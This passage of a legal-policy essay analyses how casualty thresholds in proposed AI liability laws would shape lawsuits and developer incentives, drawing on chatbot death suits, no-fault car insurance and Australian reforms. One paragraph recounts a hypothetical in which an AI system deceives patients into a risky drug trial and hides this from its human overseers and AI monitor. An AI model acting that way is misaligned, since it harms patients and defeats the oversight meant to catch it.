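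That verdict wouldn't bind families that took no part in the trial, so another family could still try to prove that the January death was one of the hundred. The death might therefore help other families reach the threshold after the dead man's own relatives had lost their case. Different juries could also reach different totals. In many courts, later plaintiffs could use a jury's finding of 100 deaths against the developer, but a finding of 99 would bind only the family that lost.

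Early settlements would also be hard to price. The value of the January family's claim depends partly on the chance that the total will reach 100. The developer can estimate that chance from all its customers' incident reports, while the family knows about only one death. A developer that expected the total to rise could buy releases cheaply before it did.

### When the developer argues that more people died

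Under the ARCH Act, the plaintiffs try to prove a large total and the developer a small one, but under SB 3444 each side would have to argue the opposite. Suppose that on the night with 99 deaths, a woman in another town also died of carbon monoxide poisoning, and nobody is sure what caused it. The developer would normally blame her boiler. With the shield available, it would have reason to say that its own model caused a 100th death, and the other 99 families would have reason to blame the boiler.

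SB 3444 counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its total of 100, so after 99 deaths, one survivor with lasting damage would be enough to reach it. It is unclear whether the bill adds up deaths from separate events. If it does, a developer with 90 deaths on record could gain from delaying every pending case, because families still waiting for trial could lose their claims when the total reached 100. Families who already had final judgments would normally keep them. Under the ARCH Act, delay could help the families instead, since a pending case could gain a strict liability claim.

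Arguing for a larger total would be risky, because the developer would be admitting that its model caused the deaths, which is often the hardest thing for a family to prove. If a court then found that the developer had been reckless or had not followed its safety plan, the developer would lose the shield but would still have admitted causation. A developer might take this risk if it were confident in its paperwork, but probably wouldn't if it had embarrassing internal emails.

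### The chatbot suits

Families are already suing over deaths they attribute to AI, mostly one death at a time and far below the thresholds. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the companion chatbot app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court, alleging that the app had caused her 14-year-old son's death. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims and that the app was not a product, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a docket summary on an app maker's website.

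Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the alleged lack of age verification, rather than ideas expressed in it. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the ruling as part of a significant shift in judicial thinking. That may overstate it, because the ruling only decided which claims could continue, and the case never went to trial. The parties agreed in principle to settle in January 2026. On October 15 Garcia dismissed the case with prejudice, so she cannot bring it again. The terms are not in the docket.

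Three days earlier, Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy protection. The company was once worth more than a billion dollars and now hopes to sell itself under court supervision, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Such a filing normally halts private lawsuits against the company, and anyone with an unpaid claim has to wait with the other creditors.

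The largest group of cases is against OpenAI. Matthew Raine sued in August 2025 over the death of his 16-year-old son. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. In February 2026 a California judge put the case into a coordinated proceeding with eleven others and paused them all until a new judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). OpenAI supported coordinating the cases, and Raine opposed it.

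By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some don't involve deaths. The eight cases in the original request include five wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns a 15-year-old who died by suicide, and in the other two the plaintiffs say ChatGPT caused their psychosis.

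These plaintiffs have records of the conversations, which is evidence the boiler families would lack. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that, according to the 15-year-old's father, the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. The families still have to prove that what the chatbot wrote caused the deaths.

Other suits concern violence against people who may never have used the product. On February 10, 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Seven suits followed in April. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence, of supplying a defective version of ChatGPT, and of failing to report the shooter to the police after flagging her account (Michigan Public (2026)). In September, students, teachers and a principal who were there filed thirty more (Bond (2026), *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs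 put image ahead of safety*). All 37 suits arise from one event, and none of the plaintiffs had to show how many others were hurt.

These plaintiffs do have to overcome defences like the one OpenAI has raised in a similar case. A woman is suing the company in Florida over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped it (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A plaintiff would face the same argument whether one person had died or 99.

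Under ordinary law, the family of a single victim can sue, and at least one judge has let such a case continue. But as of October 25, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen. State attorneys general are also suing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight such suits filed on October 14. Moen reports that the state suits against OpenAI rely on consumer protection law and that no court had ruled on any of them.

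These cases also show how strangely a count of deaths could work. Under the ARCH Act, a suicide, a shooting and a medical mistake linked to one developer's models could all count towards the same total. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed her schedule for reducing her medication (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). An unrelated plaintiff who wanted to include her death in the hundred would have to prove what caused it, and if her parents had already settled, there might be no court finding to rely on. Two courts considering the same deaths might each make a finding. That could already happen, since a federal judge refused in April to pause a suit against OpenAI over two deaths that are also the subject of a state case (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be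 halted* (2026)).

Illinois's SB 3444 could let developers use the families' own arguments in their defense. In four of the first eight coordinated cases, the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI broke a California law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The bill's liability shield covers harm from conduct that would be a crime if a human did it, including aiding and abetting a crime. A family that proved the chatbot's conduct met that description would help the developer establish one element of the shield. The developer would still have to show 100 deaths or serious injuries and convince a court that a conversation with a user involves no meaningful human intervention.

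### If ordinary claims survive

A threshold harms nobody if everyone keeps the claims they had before, which answers most of these worries. The ARCH Act has a savings clause, so the family in a 99-death event is no worse off than it would be without the Act, and the family in a 100-death event is better off. The same reasoning applies to SB 53 but not to SB 3444, which removes claims above its threshold.

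Even where the reply works, the savings clause helps only people who already have a claim worth bringing. People with physical injuries have a negligence claim, but someone whose only injury is emotional may have none, and some losses are too small to sue over alone. A state's savings clause also can't stop Congress from preempting a claim, so it matters that the federal FRONTIER Act leaves general tort law alone for everyone but auditors, and it will matter whether any later bill does the same.

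Judges would also have to keep developing ordinary law as if the threshold weren't there. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model behaves in a way that closely resembles a crime, courts should let the plaintiff go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. That would help the boiler families however many people died, and the 100-death threshold would matter much less. But a judge in a state with the ARCH Act might reason that the legislature had already set 100 deaths as the point at which victims get an easier case. If so, families in smaller disasters would be left with current law, without the improvements they might otherwise have gained.

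Finally, a family can collect only if the developer can pay. Suppose a man died two years before the boiler accident and his family is still trying to prove carelessness. The 100 boiler families don't have to prove carelessness, so they may reach judgment or settle first. If their claims exhaust the developer's money, the man's family may collect little or nothing on its negligence claim.

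## Does a threshold make lawsuits cheaper?

Under a casualty threshold, the two sides can also argue about how many people the model hurt. In older areas of law, though, legislators adopted severity thresholds largely to save money on lawsuits. A claim over a sprained neck, like a claim over a death, needs a lawyer, medical records and perhaps an expert, so a small claim can cost more to fight than it is worth. If the law bars small claims, courts have fewer cases to hear, defendants have fewer to defend, and insurers no longer have to set money aside for minor disputes.

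American car accidents give this argument some support. *Tort Thresholds, Auto Claim Behavior and Auto Choice Reform* (1998), by the defence lawyers Rocheford and Malloy, quotes an insurance industry study of 62,000 people whose injury claims insurers settled in 1992. Claimants against other drivers received an average of $1.87 for every dollar they had lost, but those who had lost less than $2,000 received more than $3. Claimants with lawyers collected $8,677 more than claimants without, yet kept only $101 more after paying the lawyer and their medical bills. This second comparison doesn't measure the effect of hiring a lawyer, because the claimants with lawyers had lost over three times as much to begin with.

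The insurance argument depends on the kind of threshold. A gate at 100 deaths would spare an insurer the small claims and leave it with the rare, enormous ones, which are the hardest to price. A shield at 100 deaths would leave it with the small claims instead. Evidence from car insurance is thin. *Pricing Auto No-Fault and Bodily Injury Liability Coverages* (Weisberg and Derrig, 1993) cites a study of the late 1970s in which insurers' results varied more in states with thresholds than in states without them, mostly for reasons unrelated to the thresholds.

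### When a lawsuit is worth bringing

In the simplest economic model, a victim sues when the chance of winning multiplied by the award exceeds the cost of the case. Someone with a 60 percent chance of winning $30,000 can expect $18,000 on average, so she won't bring a case that costs $25,000, even without a threshold. A threshold only affects claims that would otherwise be worth bringing and that fall, or might fall, below it.

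In American injury cases the lawyer usually does this calculation, because the lawyer pays the costs up front and takes a share of any award, often a third. The table uses invented figures for one of the boiler families, whose claim is worth $3 million. The family has an 80 percent chance of proving that the agent caused the death and a 50 percent chance of proving carelessness, and the case costs $300,000. Trying to prove that 100 people died costs another $150,000 and has a 50 percent chance of success. The table treats the three questions as independent.

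| Rule | Chance of winning | Average award | Lawyer's third | Cost of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law: prove causation and carelessness | 40% | $1.2 million | $400,000 | $300,000 |
| Gate: prove 100 deaths as well | 20% | $600,000 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| Stricter-rule trigger: prove causation, and either carelessness or 100 deaths | 60% | $1.8 million | $600,000 | $450,000 |

A lawyer would take the case under ordinary law but turn it down under the gate. This holds even if 100 people did die, because the lawyer has to decide before anyone has established the death toll. A gate therefore blocks some of the claims it is meant to allow. Under the trigger, the lawyer would take the case and argue both theories, so the developer would face a more expensive suit.

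Whether a gate saves money overall depends on how many suits it removes. Suppose 1,000 people would sue, and each suit costs the two sides $40,000 together. A gate that removes half of them saves $20 million, so proving the threshold could add up to $40,000 to each remaining suit before the saving disappeared. If the gate removes only 100 suits, the saving disappears once proving the threshold adds about $4,400 to each remaining suit. A trigger with a savings clause removes no suits, so it can save money only if dropping the argument about carelessness saves more than arguing about total harm costs.

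### Thresholds in no-fault car insurance

Under no-fault insurance, an injured person claims medical costs and lost wages from her own insurer, whoever caused the crash. In exchange, she can't sue the other driver for pain and suffering unless her injury crosses a threshold. The threshold can be monetary, meaning an amount of medical expenses, or verbal, meaning a list of serious injuries such as a fracture or the loss of sight. Massachusetts, the first state to adopt no-fault, uses both, and a victim has to meet only one. Finbury & Sullivan's *Massachusetts Automobile Insurance Law* quotes a 1981 judgment that lists the law's purposes as including fewer small cases in the courts, quick payment and cheaper insurance.

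These thresholds removed many claims. *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents* (Hammitt and Rolph, 1985) used insurance claims data to estimate that modest thresholds halved the number of people who successfully claimed against another driver, and that the strictest might exclude nine-tenths. According to Knowledge at Wharton, 70 percent of accident victims in no-fault states whose claims insurers settled between 1977 and 1997 could not claim against the other driver. The share was 79 percent in Hawaii and 48 percent in Massachusetts.

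The remaining claimants also had to prove that they met a threshold. In Minnesota, as Rocheford and Malloy explain, a claimant must allege in the complaint that she has met one, such as $4,000 in medical expenses, 60 days of disability or a permanent injury. The defence can then demand her medical, work and school records and have its own doctor examine her. Judges can rarely decide before trial whether she has met the threshold, so the question usually goes to the jury unless the parties settle. In one case, a truck driver with neck pain did not reach a jury because he had been confined to his house for only three days.

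Lawyers have also fought over what counts towards the monetary threshold. In 1996 the city of Somerville, Massachusetts, asked a court to dismiss a claim by someone with over $2,000 in chiropractic bills, arguing that chiropractic care wasn't "medical" (McHugh (1996), in *Barry v. Payne*). In another Massachusetts case, *Lima v. Marshall*, the threshold was the only issue on appeal.

Still, disputing whether an injury met the threshold was fairly cheap in car cases, because the claimant had her own bills and her doctor could explain them. Only about six in every thousand injury claims against other drivers reached a verdict in 1992, so most disputes over the threshold also end in negotiation. If the arithmetic above favours a threshold anywhere, it should do so in car cases.

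### Massachusetts raises its threshold to $2,000

The Massachusetts threshold had been $500 since the early 1970s, and rising medical prices had made it easier to cross. The share of no-fault claimants who could also claim against the other driver grew from 26 percent in 1977 to 54 percent in 1987. The legislature raised the threshold to $2,000 for accidents from 1989 onward.

Weisberg and Derrig used a sample of 474 claims from accidents in 1985 and 1986 to predict the effect of the new threshold. They predicted that if patients, doctors and lawyers behaved as before, the number of claims for pain and suffering would fall to 58 percent of its old level, after allowing for a general rise in no-fault claims. If people with bills that already looked inflated padded them further, to about $2,200, the number would fall to 80 percent.

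Weisberg and Derrig examined 1,154 claims from 1989 and reported that the expected decline had not happened. Their more pessimistic prediction was off by about half as much as the other, which puts the actual number close to its level before the change. The cost of injury claims per insured car fell from $102.88 in 1988 to $100.24 in 1989, then rose to $135.19 by 1991.

A third sample, of 839 no-fault claims, helps to explain why. Weisberg and Derrig estimated that a claimant who had a lawyer, saw only a chiropractor and was partly disabled for five weeks had an 85 percent chance of passing $2,000. The same claimant had a 2 percent chance without a lawyer and with a medical doctor instead of a chiropractor. For people with only sprains and strains, the measured seriousness of the injury explained 4 percent of the variation in medical charges. That figure rose to 78 percent when the model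 included treatment and the claimant's behaviour. Tobias writes in *If Only Mass Were Mich* that the average number of visits to doctors and chiropractors after an accident rose from 13 to 30 in the year after the change, though Tobias was campaigning for a different system.

This evidence doesn't prove that the threshold caused the extra treatment. People with worse injuries are more likely to hire lawyers, and Weisberg and Derrig warn that a causal reading of their equations may be speculative. They also compared Massachusetts only with its own past, and Derrig worked for the state's car insurers. Other features of the state's system raised costs. Derrig and Tennyson (2011), in *The Impact of Rate Regulation on Claims*, found that claim costs in Massachusetts were about 29 percent above the expected level from 1978 to 1998, and they attribute this to rules that held down premiums for high-risk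 drivers. The gap with other states narrowed during the 1990s, after the 1989 reform and the opening of an insurance fraud bureau in 1991. The higher threshold may have helped, but the fraud bureau could equally explain the improvement.

### Inflated claims and rising costs in other states

Hammitt and Rolph found little evidence that claimants padded their bills to cross monetary thresholds. Later work at RAND, the research institute that published their study, found much more. Carroll, Abrahamse and Vaiana (1996), in *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?*, plotted the medical costs of sprains and similar injuries in Hawaii, which had a monetary threshold, and in New York, which had a verbal one. Hawaii's costs bunched just above its threshold, an amount that few claims in New York reached. The results may differ from those of 1985 because lawyers and clinics had since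 learned how to use the rules, but the two studies also used different methods.

Thresholds aren't the only reason people exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues also counted soft injuries, such as sprains, for each hard injury, such as a fracture, assuming that an invented injury will nearly always be soft. All 18 states with the highest ratios let people sue without any threshold. A monetary threshold seems to discourage some people from inventing an injury while encouraging others to run up bills for a real one. The estimate uses New York and Michigan as baselines for honest claims, so if other states have different kinds of accidents, the difference would look like fraud.

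RAND's 2010 review of no-fault auto insurance found that injury costs in no-fault states, which restrict lawsuits, were 12 percent higher than in states with ordinary liability insurance in 1987. By 2004 they were 73 percent higher (Insurance Journal, 2010). According to the abstract of the review, *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, the two groups of states had also grown more alike in their litigation patterns, excess claims and payments for pain and suffering.

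The 73 percent mostly reflects medical costs, so it is weak evidence about lawsuits. No-fault insurers pay medical bills that health insurers might otherwise pay, and the review didn't measure how much of the cost had only shifted from health insurers. An earlier study that Rocheford and Malloy quote found that every no-fault plan reduced the cost of handling claims, even where total costs rose. Thresholds in car insurance probably did save on legal expenses, but people changed their behaviour and the savings didn't lower drivers' premiums.

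Thresholds didn't stop claimants from hiring lawyers either. In Florida, which uses a verbal threshold, more than half of people claiming on their own no-fault cover hired a lawyer in 2012, compared with 12 percent in Kansas (Carrier Management (2014)). The wording of a verbal threshold also matters. Weisberg and Derrig report that Michigan and New York saved significantly with strict lists of injuries, while claimants in Florida could easily get around the state's looser list.

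### Australia's injury thresholds

Australian states began restricting injury claims in 2002, after several well-publicised lawsuits and the collapse of two major insurers. *The Australian Picture* (Luntz, 2004) describes these events and argues that the reforms might do more harm than good. New South Wales stopped awarding damages for pain and suffering unless the injury was at least 15 percent as severe as the most extreme case. Victoria required more than 5 percent permanent impairment for most physical injuries. Extra treatment raises a patient's medical bills but doesn't by itself raise these percentages.

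Claims fell 60 percent nationally by 2004–05, according to a report by Ted Wright, a professor at the University of Newcastle in Australia. The report found falls of 63.2 percent in New South Wales, 70.6 percent in Queensland and 81.5 percent in Victoria (AILA's *Tort reforms’ impact on claims high* (2006)). These figures exclude motor and workplace accidents. The Law Council of Australia, which represents lawyers, commissioned the report, and it concluded that there had been no justification for the reforms (Lawyers Weekly's *Final report* (2006)).

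Court records also show a fall in filings. Lawyers Weekly (2006) reported that civil filings in the middle-tier courts of New South Wales and Victoria dropped by 45 percent between 2001–02 and 2004–05. But that period starts in an unusual year. The New South Wales District Court's *2003 Annual Review* records more than 20,000 filings in 2001, as claimants rushed to beat the new law, and fewer than 13,000 in 2002. Comparing 2000 with 2004 avoids most of this distortion and still shows a large fall, from 15,070 cases to 6,275.

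The injury threshold may not be the only reason filings fell. New South Wales also capped legal fees in injury cases worth less than $100,000, which would lead lawyers to turn away small cases even without a threshold. Insurers cautioned that most liability claims never reach a court, so filings are an imperfect measure of claims (Insurance News). The president of the Law Council said the laws had prevented over 40 percent of claimants from pursuing their rights. A count of filings doesn't show how many of the missing cases were weak, how many were good claims that had become too expensive to bring, or whether the remaining cases cost more to fight.

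### "Serious harm" in English libel law

English defamation law allows a closer look at the cost of proving a threshold. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. A business must show serious financial loss. Members of Parliament wanted to keep trivial cases out of court and make it less common for people to silence critics with libel threats (Scottish Legal News' *Libel Reform Campaign welcomes Supreme Court judgment on ‘serious harm’ in Lachaux*).

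Bruno Lachaux sued three newspaper publishers over five articles from early 2014 that contained allegations of domestic abuse. The parties disagreed about what the new test required, and that dispute took up much of five years. Lachaux won in the High Court in 2015, and the case went on to the Court of Appeal and then the UK Supreme Court, which ruled for him unanimously in June 2019.

The Supreme Court held that the Act had raised the threshold for a claim, and that judges must consider a statement's actual impact as well as the meaning of its words (Matrix Legal Support Service (2019), in *New Judgment*). Judges could often presume harm from the words alone before the Act, but the claimant now has to prove it as a fact. The burden needn't be heavy, because the court accepted inferences from the meaning of the articles, Lachaux's situation, the circumstances of publication and what was likely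 to follow from them, as Wiggin explains.

Lachaux's case was long partly because it was the first to settle what a new statute meant, and later claimants can rely on the answer. One case also can't show how many trivial claims people decided not to bring. But it suggests what the first family to sue under a new casualty threshold might face, especially given the ambiguities in the ARCH Act and SB 3444.

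### What carries over to 100 casualties

Extra chiropractor visits can push a car accident claim over a monetary threshold, but a claimant has no similar way to reach a threshold of 100 deaths. Deaths are hard to invent, and one family's exaggeration would add at most one to the count. The car insurance evidence therefore transfers badly on this point, and supporters of a casualty threshold could fairly say that such a threshold avoids the main weakness of a monetary one.

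Injury counts, which the ARCH Act and SB 3444 also use, are easier to inflate. Suppose the boiler accident leaves 470 people with lasting symptoms, and one law firm represents 200 of them. Each successful claim is worth $200,000. If the total reached the ARCH Act's threshold of 500, the families would no longer have to prove carelessness, and their chance of winning would rise from 40 to 80 percent. That would add $16 million to the expected value of the firm's cases and over $5 million to its fees. The firm would have a strong reason to advertise for 30 more victims and to accept people whose headaches might have another cause. The developer would have an equally strong reason to dispute each added claim.

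The extra issue would also cost far more to prove than it does after a car crash. A driver can prove $2,000 in treatment from her own records, but a boiler family would need evidence about 99 strangers, many of whose relatives might not want to share it. If an expert's work on each death costs $50,000, proving the other 99 costs about $5 million. That is about $50,000 per family if 100 families split the cost in a single proceeding, but the total would be nearly $500 million if every family had to prove it separately.

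An AI threshold would reduce lawsuits as the no-fault and Australian rules did only if it barred suits over harm below it and had no savings clause preserving other claims. None of the main AI texts does this. Such a threshold would bar nearly every suit that families have brought against chatbot companies so far. No-fault insurance paid the medical bills of people whose injuries fell below the threshold, but victims of a sub-threshold AI accident would have only whatever their own health or life insurance covered.

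The ARCH Act could save money only in the largest cases, where carelessness would no longer matter and plaintiffs might not need to gather expensive evidence of it. But plaintiffs who weren't sure their case would meet the 100-death threshold would probably argue carelessness anyway, as the boiler family's lawyer would.

SB 3444 would block some lawsuits, but they are the ones that cost the least per victim. Suppose it costs $6 million to establish how carelessly a developer tested its model, whether one family sues or 300 do. Split among 300 families, that is $20,000 each, a small part of a $3 million claim. One family suing alone would have to spend twice what its claim is worth. Yet the shield would block the 300 families' claims and still let the single family sue.

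## What do developers guard against when liability changes at a line?

Lawsuits also protect people who never bring one, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. A severity threshold changes which accidents a developer expects to pay for, and therefore which precautions are worth buying. The example below illustrates this with invented figures.

### Three risks and two precautions

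Suppose a developer faces three risks each year: a 5 percent chance of a small accident that does $10 million of harm, a 0.5 percent chance of a serious accident that does $300 million, and a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe that does $5 billion. Multiplying each chance by the harm gives $0.5 million, $1.5 million and $5 million, so the expected harm is $7 million a year. Most of that comes from the catastrophe, which would happen about once in a thousand years.

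Precaution A makes the agent ask a person before it deletes files or moves money. It costs $0.6 million a year and halves the chance of small and serious accidents, which prevents $1 million of harm. Precaution B is a team that tests new models for dangerous hacking skills and locks them down. It costs $1 million a year and halves the chance of a catastrophe, which prevents $2.5 million of harm. Each precaution prevents more harm than it costs, so a developer that paid for all the harm it caused would buy both.

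The table shows what each precaution would save the developer in damages per year. The developer buys it if the saving exceeds the cost.

| Rule | A saves (cost $0.6 million) | B saves (cost $1 million) | Developer buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability for all harm | $1 million | $2.5 million | Both |
| Liability only above $1 billion | Nothing | $2.5 million | B |
| Full liability below $1 billion, shield above | $1 million | Nothing | A |
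| Ordinary law, with victims recovering 30% | $0.3 million | $0.75 million | Neither |
| Ordinary law at 30% below $1 billion, full liability above | $0.3 million | $2.5 million | B |
| Ordinary law at 30% below $1 billion, shield above | $0.3 million | Nothing | Neither |

With both precautions, the model's expected harm is $3.5 million a year. That rises to $4.5 million under a rule that imposes liability only above $1 billion, and to $6 million under a shield above $1 billion with full liability below. The shield looks worse because most of the expected harm in this example comes from the catastrophe.

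The 30 percent rows are closer to real life, since many victims never sue, some lose for lack of evidence and others settle for little. Victims would have to recover 60 percent of their losses for the developer to buy A, and 40 percent for it to buy B. These rows assume that the developer pays the same share whether or not it was careful, but negligence law is supposed to reward care. If courts cleared every developer that had A in place, A would save the whole expected bill of $0.6 million, which is what A costs.

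The ARCH Act resembles the fifth row. Under it, the developer does not buy A, which it would buy under full liability. Compared with ordinary law, the Act adds B and loses nothing, unless the developer has a fixed number of safety engineers and moves them from A to B. SB 3444 resembles the last row. In this example its shield changes nothing, because the developer would not buy B under ordinary law either. But if victims recovered half their losses, ordinary law would give the developer a reason to buy B, and the shield would remove that reason.

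A duty trigger changes none of these sums. Under SB 53, a large developer would have to explain what it does instead of B, but the statute would not require it to buy B.

### The jump at the line

Suppose an accident is on course to cause $1.05 billion of damage, and the developer can limit it to $0.95 billion. Doing so reduces victims' losses by $100 million under every liability rule, but the developer's gain varies greatly from rule to rule.

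| Rule | Pays at $1.05 billion | Pays at $0.95 billion | Gain from staying under the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $1.05 billion | $950 million | $100 million |
| Liability only above the line | $1.05 billion | Nothing | $1.05 billion |
| 30% below, full liability above | $1.05 billion | $285 million | $765 million |
| Full liability below, shield above | Nothing | $950 million | A loss of $950 million |
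| 30% below, shield above | Nothing | $285 million | A loss of $285 million |
| Duty trigger, 30% on both sides | $315 million | $285 million | $30 million |

Under a rule like the ARCH Act's, the last $100 million of damage costs the developer over seven times as much as it costs the victims. The developer would gain as much by persuading a court that $100 million of the damage was lost revenue, which may not count as property damage, as by preventing that damage. It would therefore spend some of the money that could go toward containing the accident on accountants instead. If the accident could never exceed $400 million, liability that starts only at $1 billion gives the developer no reason to stop it at $100 million.

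Developers rarely know how large a loss will become, so the jump in liability at the line affects their incentives over a range of accidents. Under the ARCH-like rule, a quicker response that lowers the chance of crossing the line by one percentage point is worth nearly $8 million to the developer, before counting any other benefit. The bill adds up damage over twelve months, so each loss leaves the developer closer to the line. A developer that had caused $900 million of damage since January would have reason to guard against $10 million accidents for the rest of the year.

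A shield has the opposite effect. Suppose a tool that instantly undoes everything an agent has done would limit a $1.4 billion accident to $600 million. Using the tool would raise the developer's liability from nothing to $600 million with a shield over full liability, or to $180 million with a shield over ordinary law.

Few managers would let an accident grow on purpose, and SB 3444 would not protect one who did. But a developer that had never paid for the undo tool would probably have been careless at most, and could keep the shield. So the shield does the most harm before an accident, when the developer decides how much to spend on being able to stop one.

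The argument for a shield is that some activities benefit people who never pay for them, and liability can put an end to those activities. Ramakrishnan quotes the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who credits a legal shield for American vaccine makers with reviving the vaccine market. But Congress also set up a fund for people injured by vaccines, whereas SB 3444 provides nothing for the families.

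### When the developer can't pay

The table of precautions assumes that the developer could pay $5 billion. If it has only $1 billion, a catastrophe costs it $1 billion and the victims bear the rest. B then saves it, on average, half of 0.1 percent of $1 billion, or $0.5 million. That is less than B costs, so the developer would still buy A but not B, even under strict liability for every dollar of harm. It would need more than $2 billion for B to be worthwhile. Being judgment-proof therefore has much the same effect as a liability shield for harm beyond what the developer can pay.

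For this developer, the ARCH Act's strict liability would start at about the point where liability stops deterring. Once damage reaches $1 billion, the company has nothing left to lose, so it gains nothing by holding the total to $1.1 billion instead of letting it reach $5 billion. A high market value doesn't solve this, because the disaster that creates the claims can also wipe out the company's value.

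Ramakrishnan describes a further danger between the accident and the judgment, when a developer that expects to lose everything may "gamble for resurrection" by taking new risks that could earn enough to keep it in business. In the example, the developer would also stop buying A, since a further $300 million loss would cost it nothing. A company racing to build superhuman AI could gamble by racing faster.

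### Charging for the catastrophe that nearly happened

One answer is to make the developer pay earlier, while it still can. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil considers the same situation as the example, where most of the expected harm comes from catastrophes that nobody could compensate. Weil would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes.

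Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that deceives patients to recruit them for a risky drug trial and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system monitoring it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, or $2 billion in expected harm. Each patient would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

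That award is 200 times the patient's loss. As Weil admits, courts dislike such high multiples and ordinarily require malice or recklessness before awarding punitive damages, so legislation may be necessary. The estimate of 0.2 percent would also be hard to defend. Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate like this, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed.

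If the developer with $1 billion caused a catastrophe, $4 billion would go unpaid, an average of $4 million a year. Small accidents happen in one year out of twenty, so under the scheme each would have to carry $80 million in punitive damages for the developer to expect to pay an extra $4 million a year. A would then save $3 million, because it halves the number of small accidents. B doesn't make small accidents rarer, so it would still save only $0.5 million, unless the jury gave a lower award against a developer that had bought B. If the jury halved the award, B would save $2.5 million and the developer would buy it.

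So the scheme depends on juries noticing B. If they don't, the developer has a strong reason to prevent the small accidents but little reason to reduce the large risk behind them. Weil raised this problem in an online discussion, warning that liability could push companies to "eliminate warning shots" without doing much about catastrophes. To address it, he proposes a formula that gives heavy weight to how much the precautions against the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

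In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil concedes that the method fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. A severity threshold can create the same failure. If only the victims of a disaster that killed 100 people could sue, the drug trial patients would have no case in which a court could award the punitive damages. Under the ARCH Act, the patients could still sue for negligence.

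### Why negligence may deter better than strict liability

Ramakrishnan argues that a developer whose liability could bankrupt it is often more careful under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either accident would bankrupt the company, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, it might escape liability altogether by showing that it chose the safer way.

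Under an ideal negligence rule, courts would accept B as reasonable care, a developer that bought B would owe nothing, and victims could otherwise count on winning. In the earlier example, a developer with $1 billion would then save $1 million by buying B, which is exactly what B costs. A developer with slightly more than $1 billion would therefore buy B, but under strict liability a developer would need over $2 billion to do so.

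The advantage has limits, as one of Ramakrishnan's illustrations shows. A developer worth $5 billion faces a 2 percent risk of causing $200 billion in harm. It can cut the risk to 1 percent for $10 million, to 0.5 percent for $50 million or to 0.1 percent for $200 million. Under strict liability it would choose the $10 million programme, because the $50 million one would cost $40 million more and reduce its expected liability by only $25 million. A negligence rule could get the developer to adopt the $50 million programme by requiring it, but this would not work for the $200 million programme, which is by far the best for society. Even with no precautions, the developer expects to lose only 2 percent of $5 billion, or $100 million.

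This argument is awkward for the ARCH Act, which would introduce strict liability where developers are most likely to run out of money. The surviving negligence claims wouldn't restore the incentive to be careful, because careful developers would go bankrupt too. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that thorough testing offers some protection from ruin under negligence, but not under strict liability.

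Weil prefers strict liability because it rewards developers for finding new precautions, whereas negligence only requires them to adopt established ones. In later work that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil also argues that when current science offers no way to prevent a model's dangerous behaviour, there is no precaution for negligence law to require. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless, and cites a 2014 Pennsylvania decision that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems to have the stronger argument about dangers a developer knew about, but it matters less for dangers nobody had thought to look for, where strict liability gives the developer a reason to look.

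### Insurance for a narrow class of catastrophes

Requiring insurance is another way to deal with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a special regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. The definition might include a dollar threshold, along with particular technical failures, weapons or damage to critical infrastructure. Liability for these events would be strict, capped and exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer. The design comes from American nuclear law, which has its own severity threshold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the Three Mile Island accident did not meet it.

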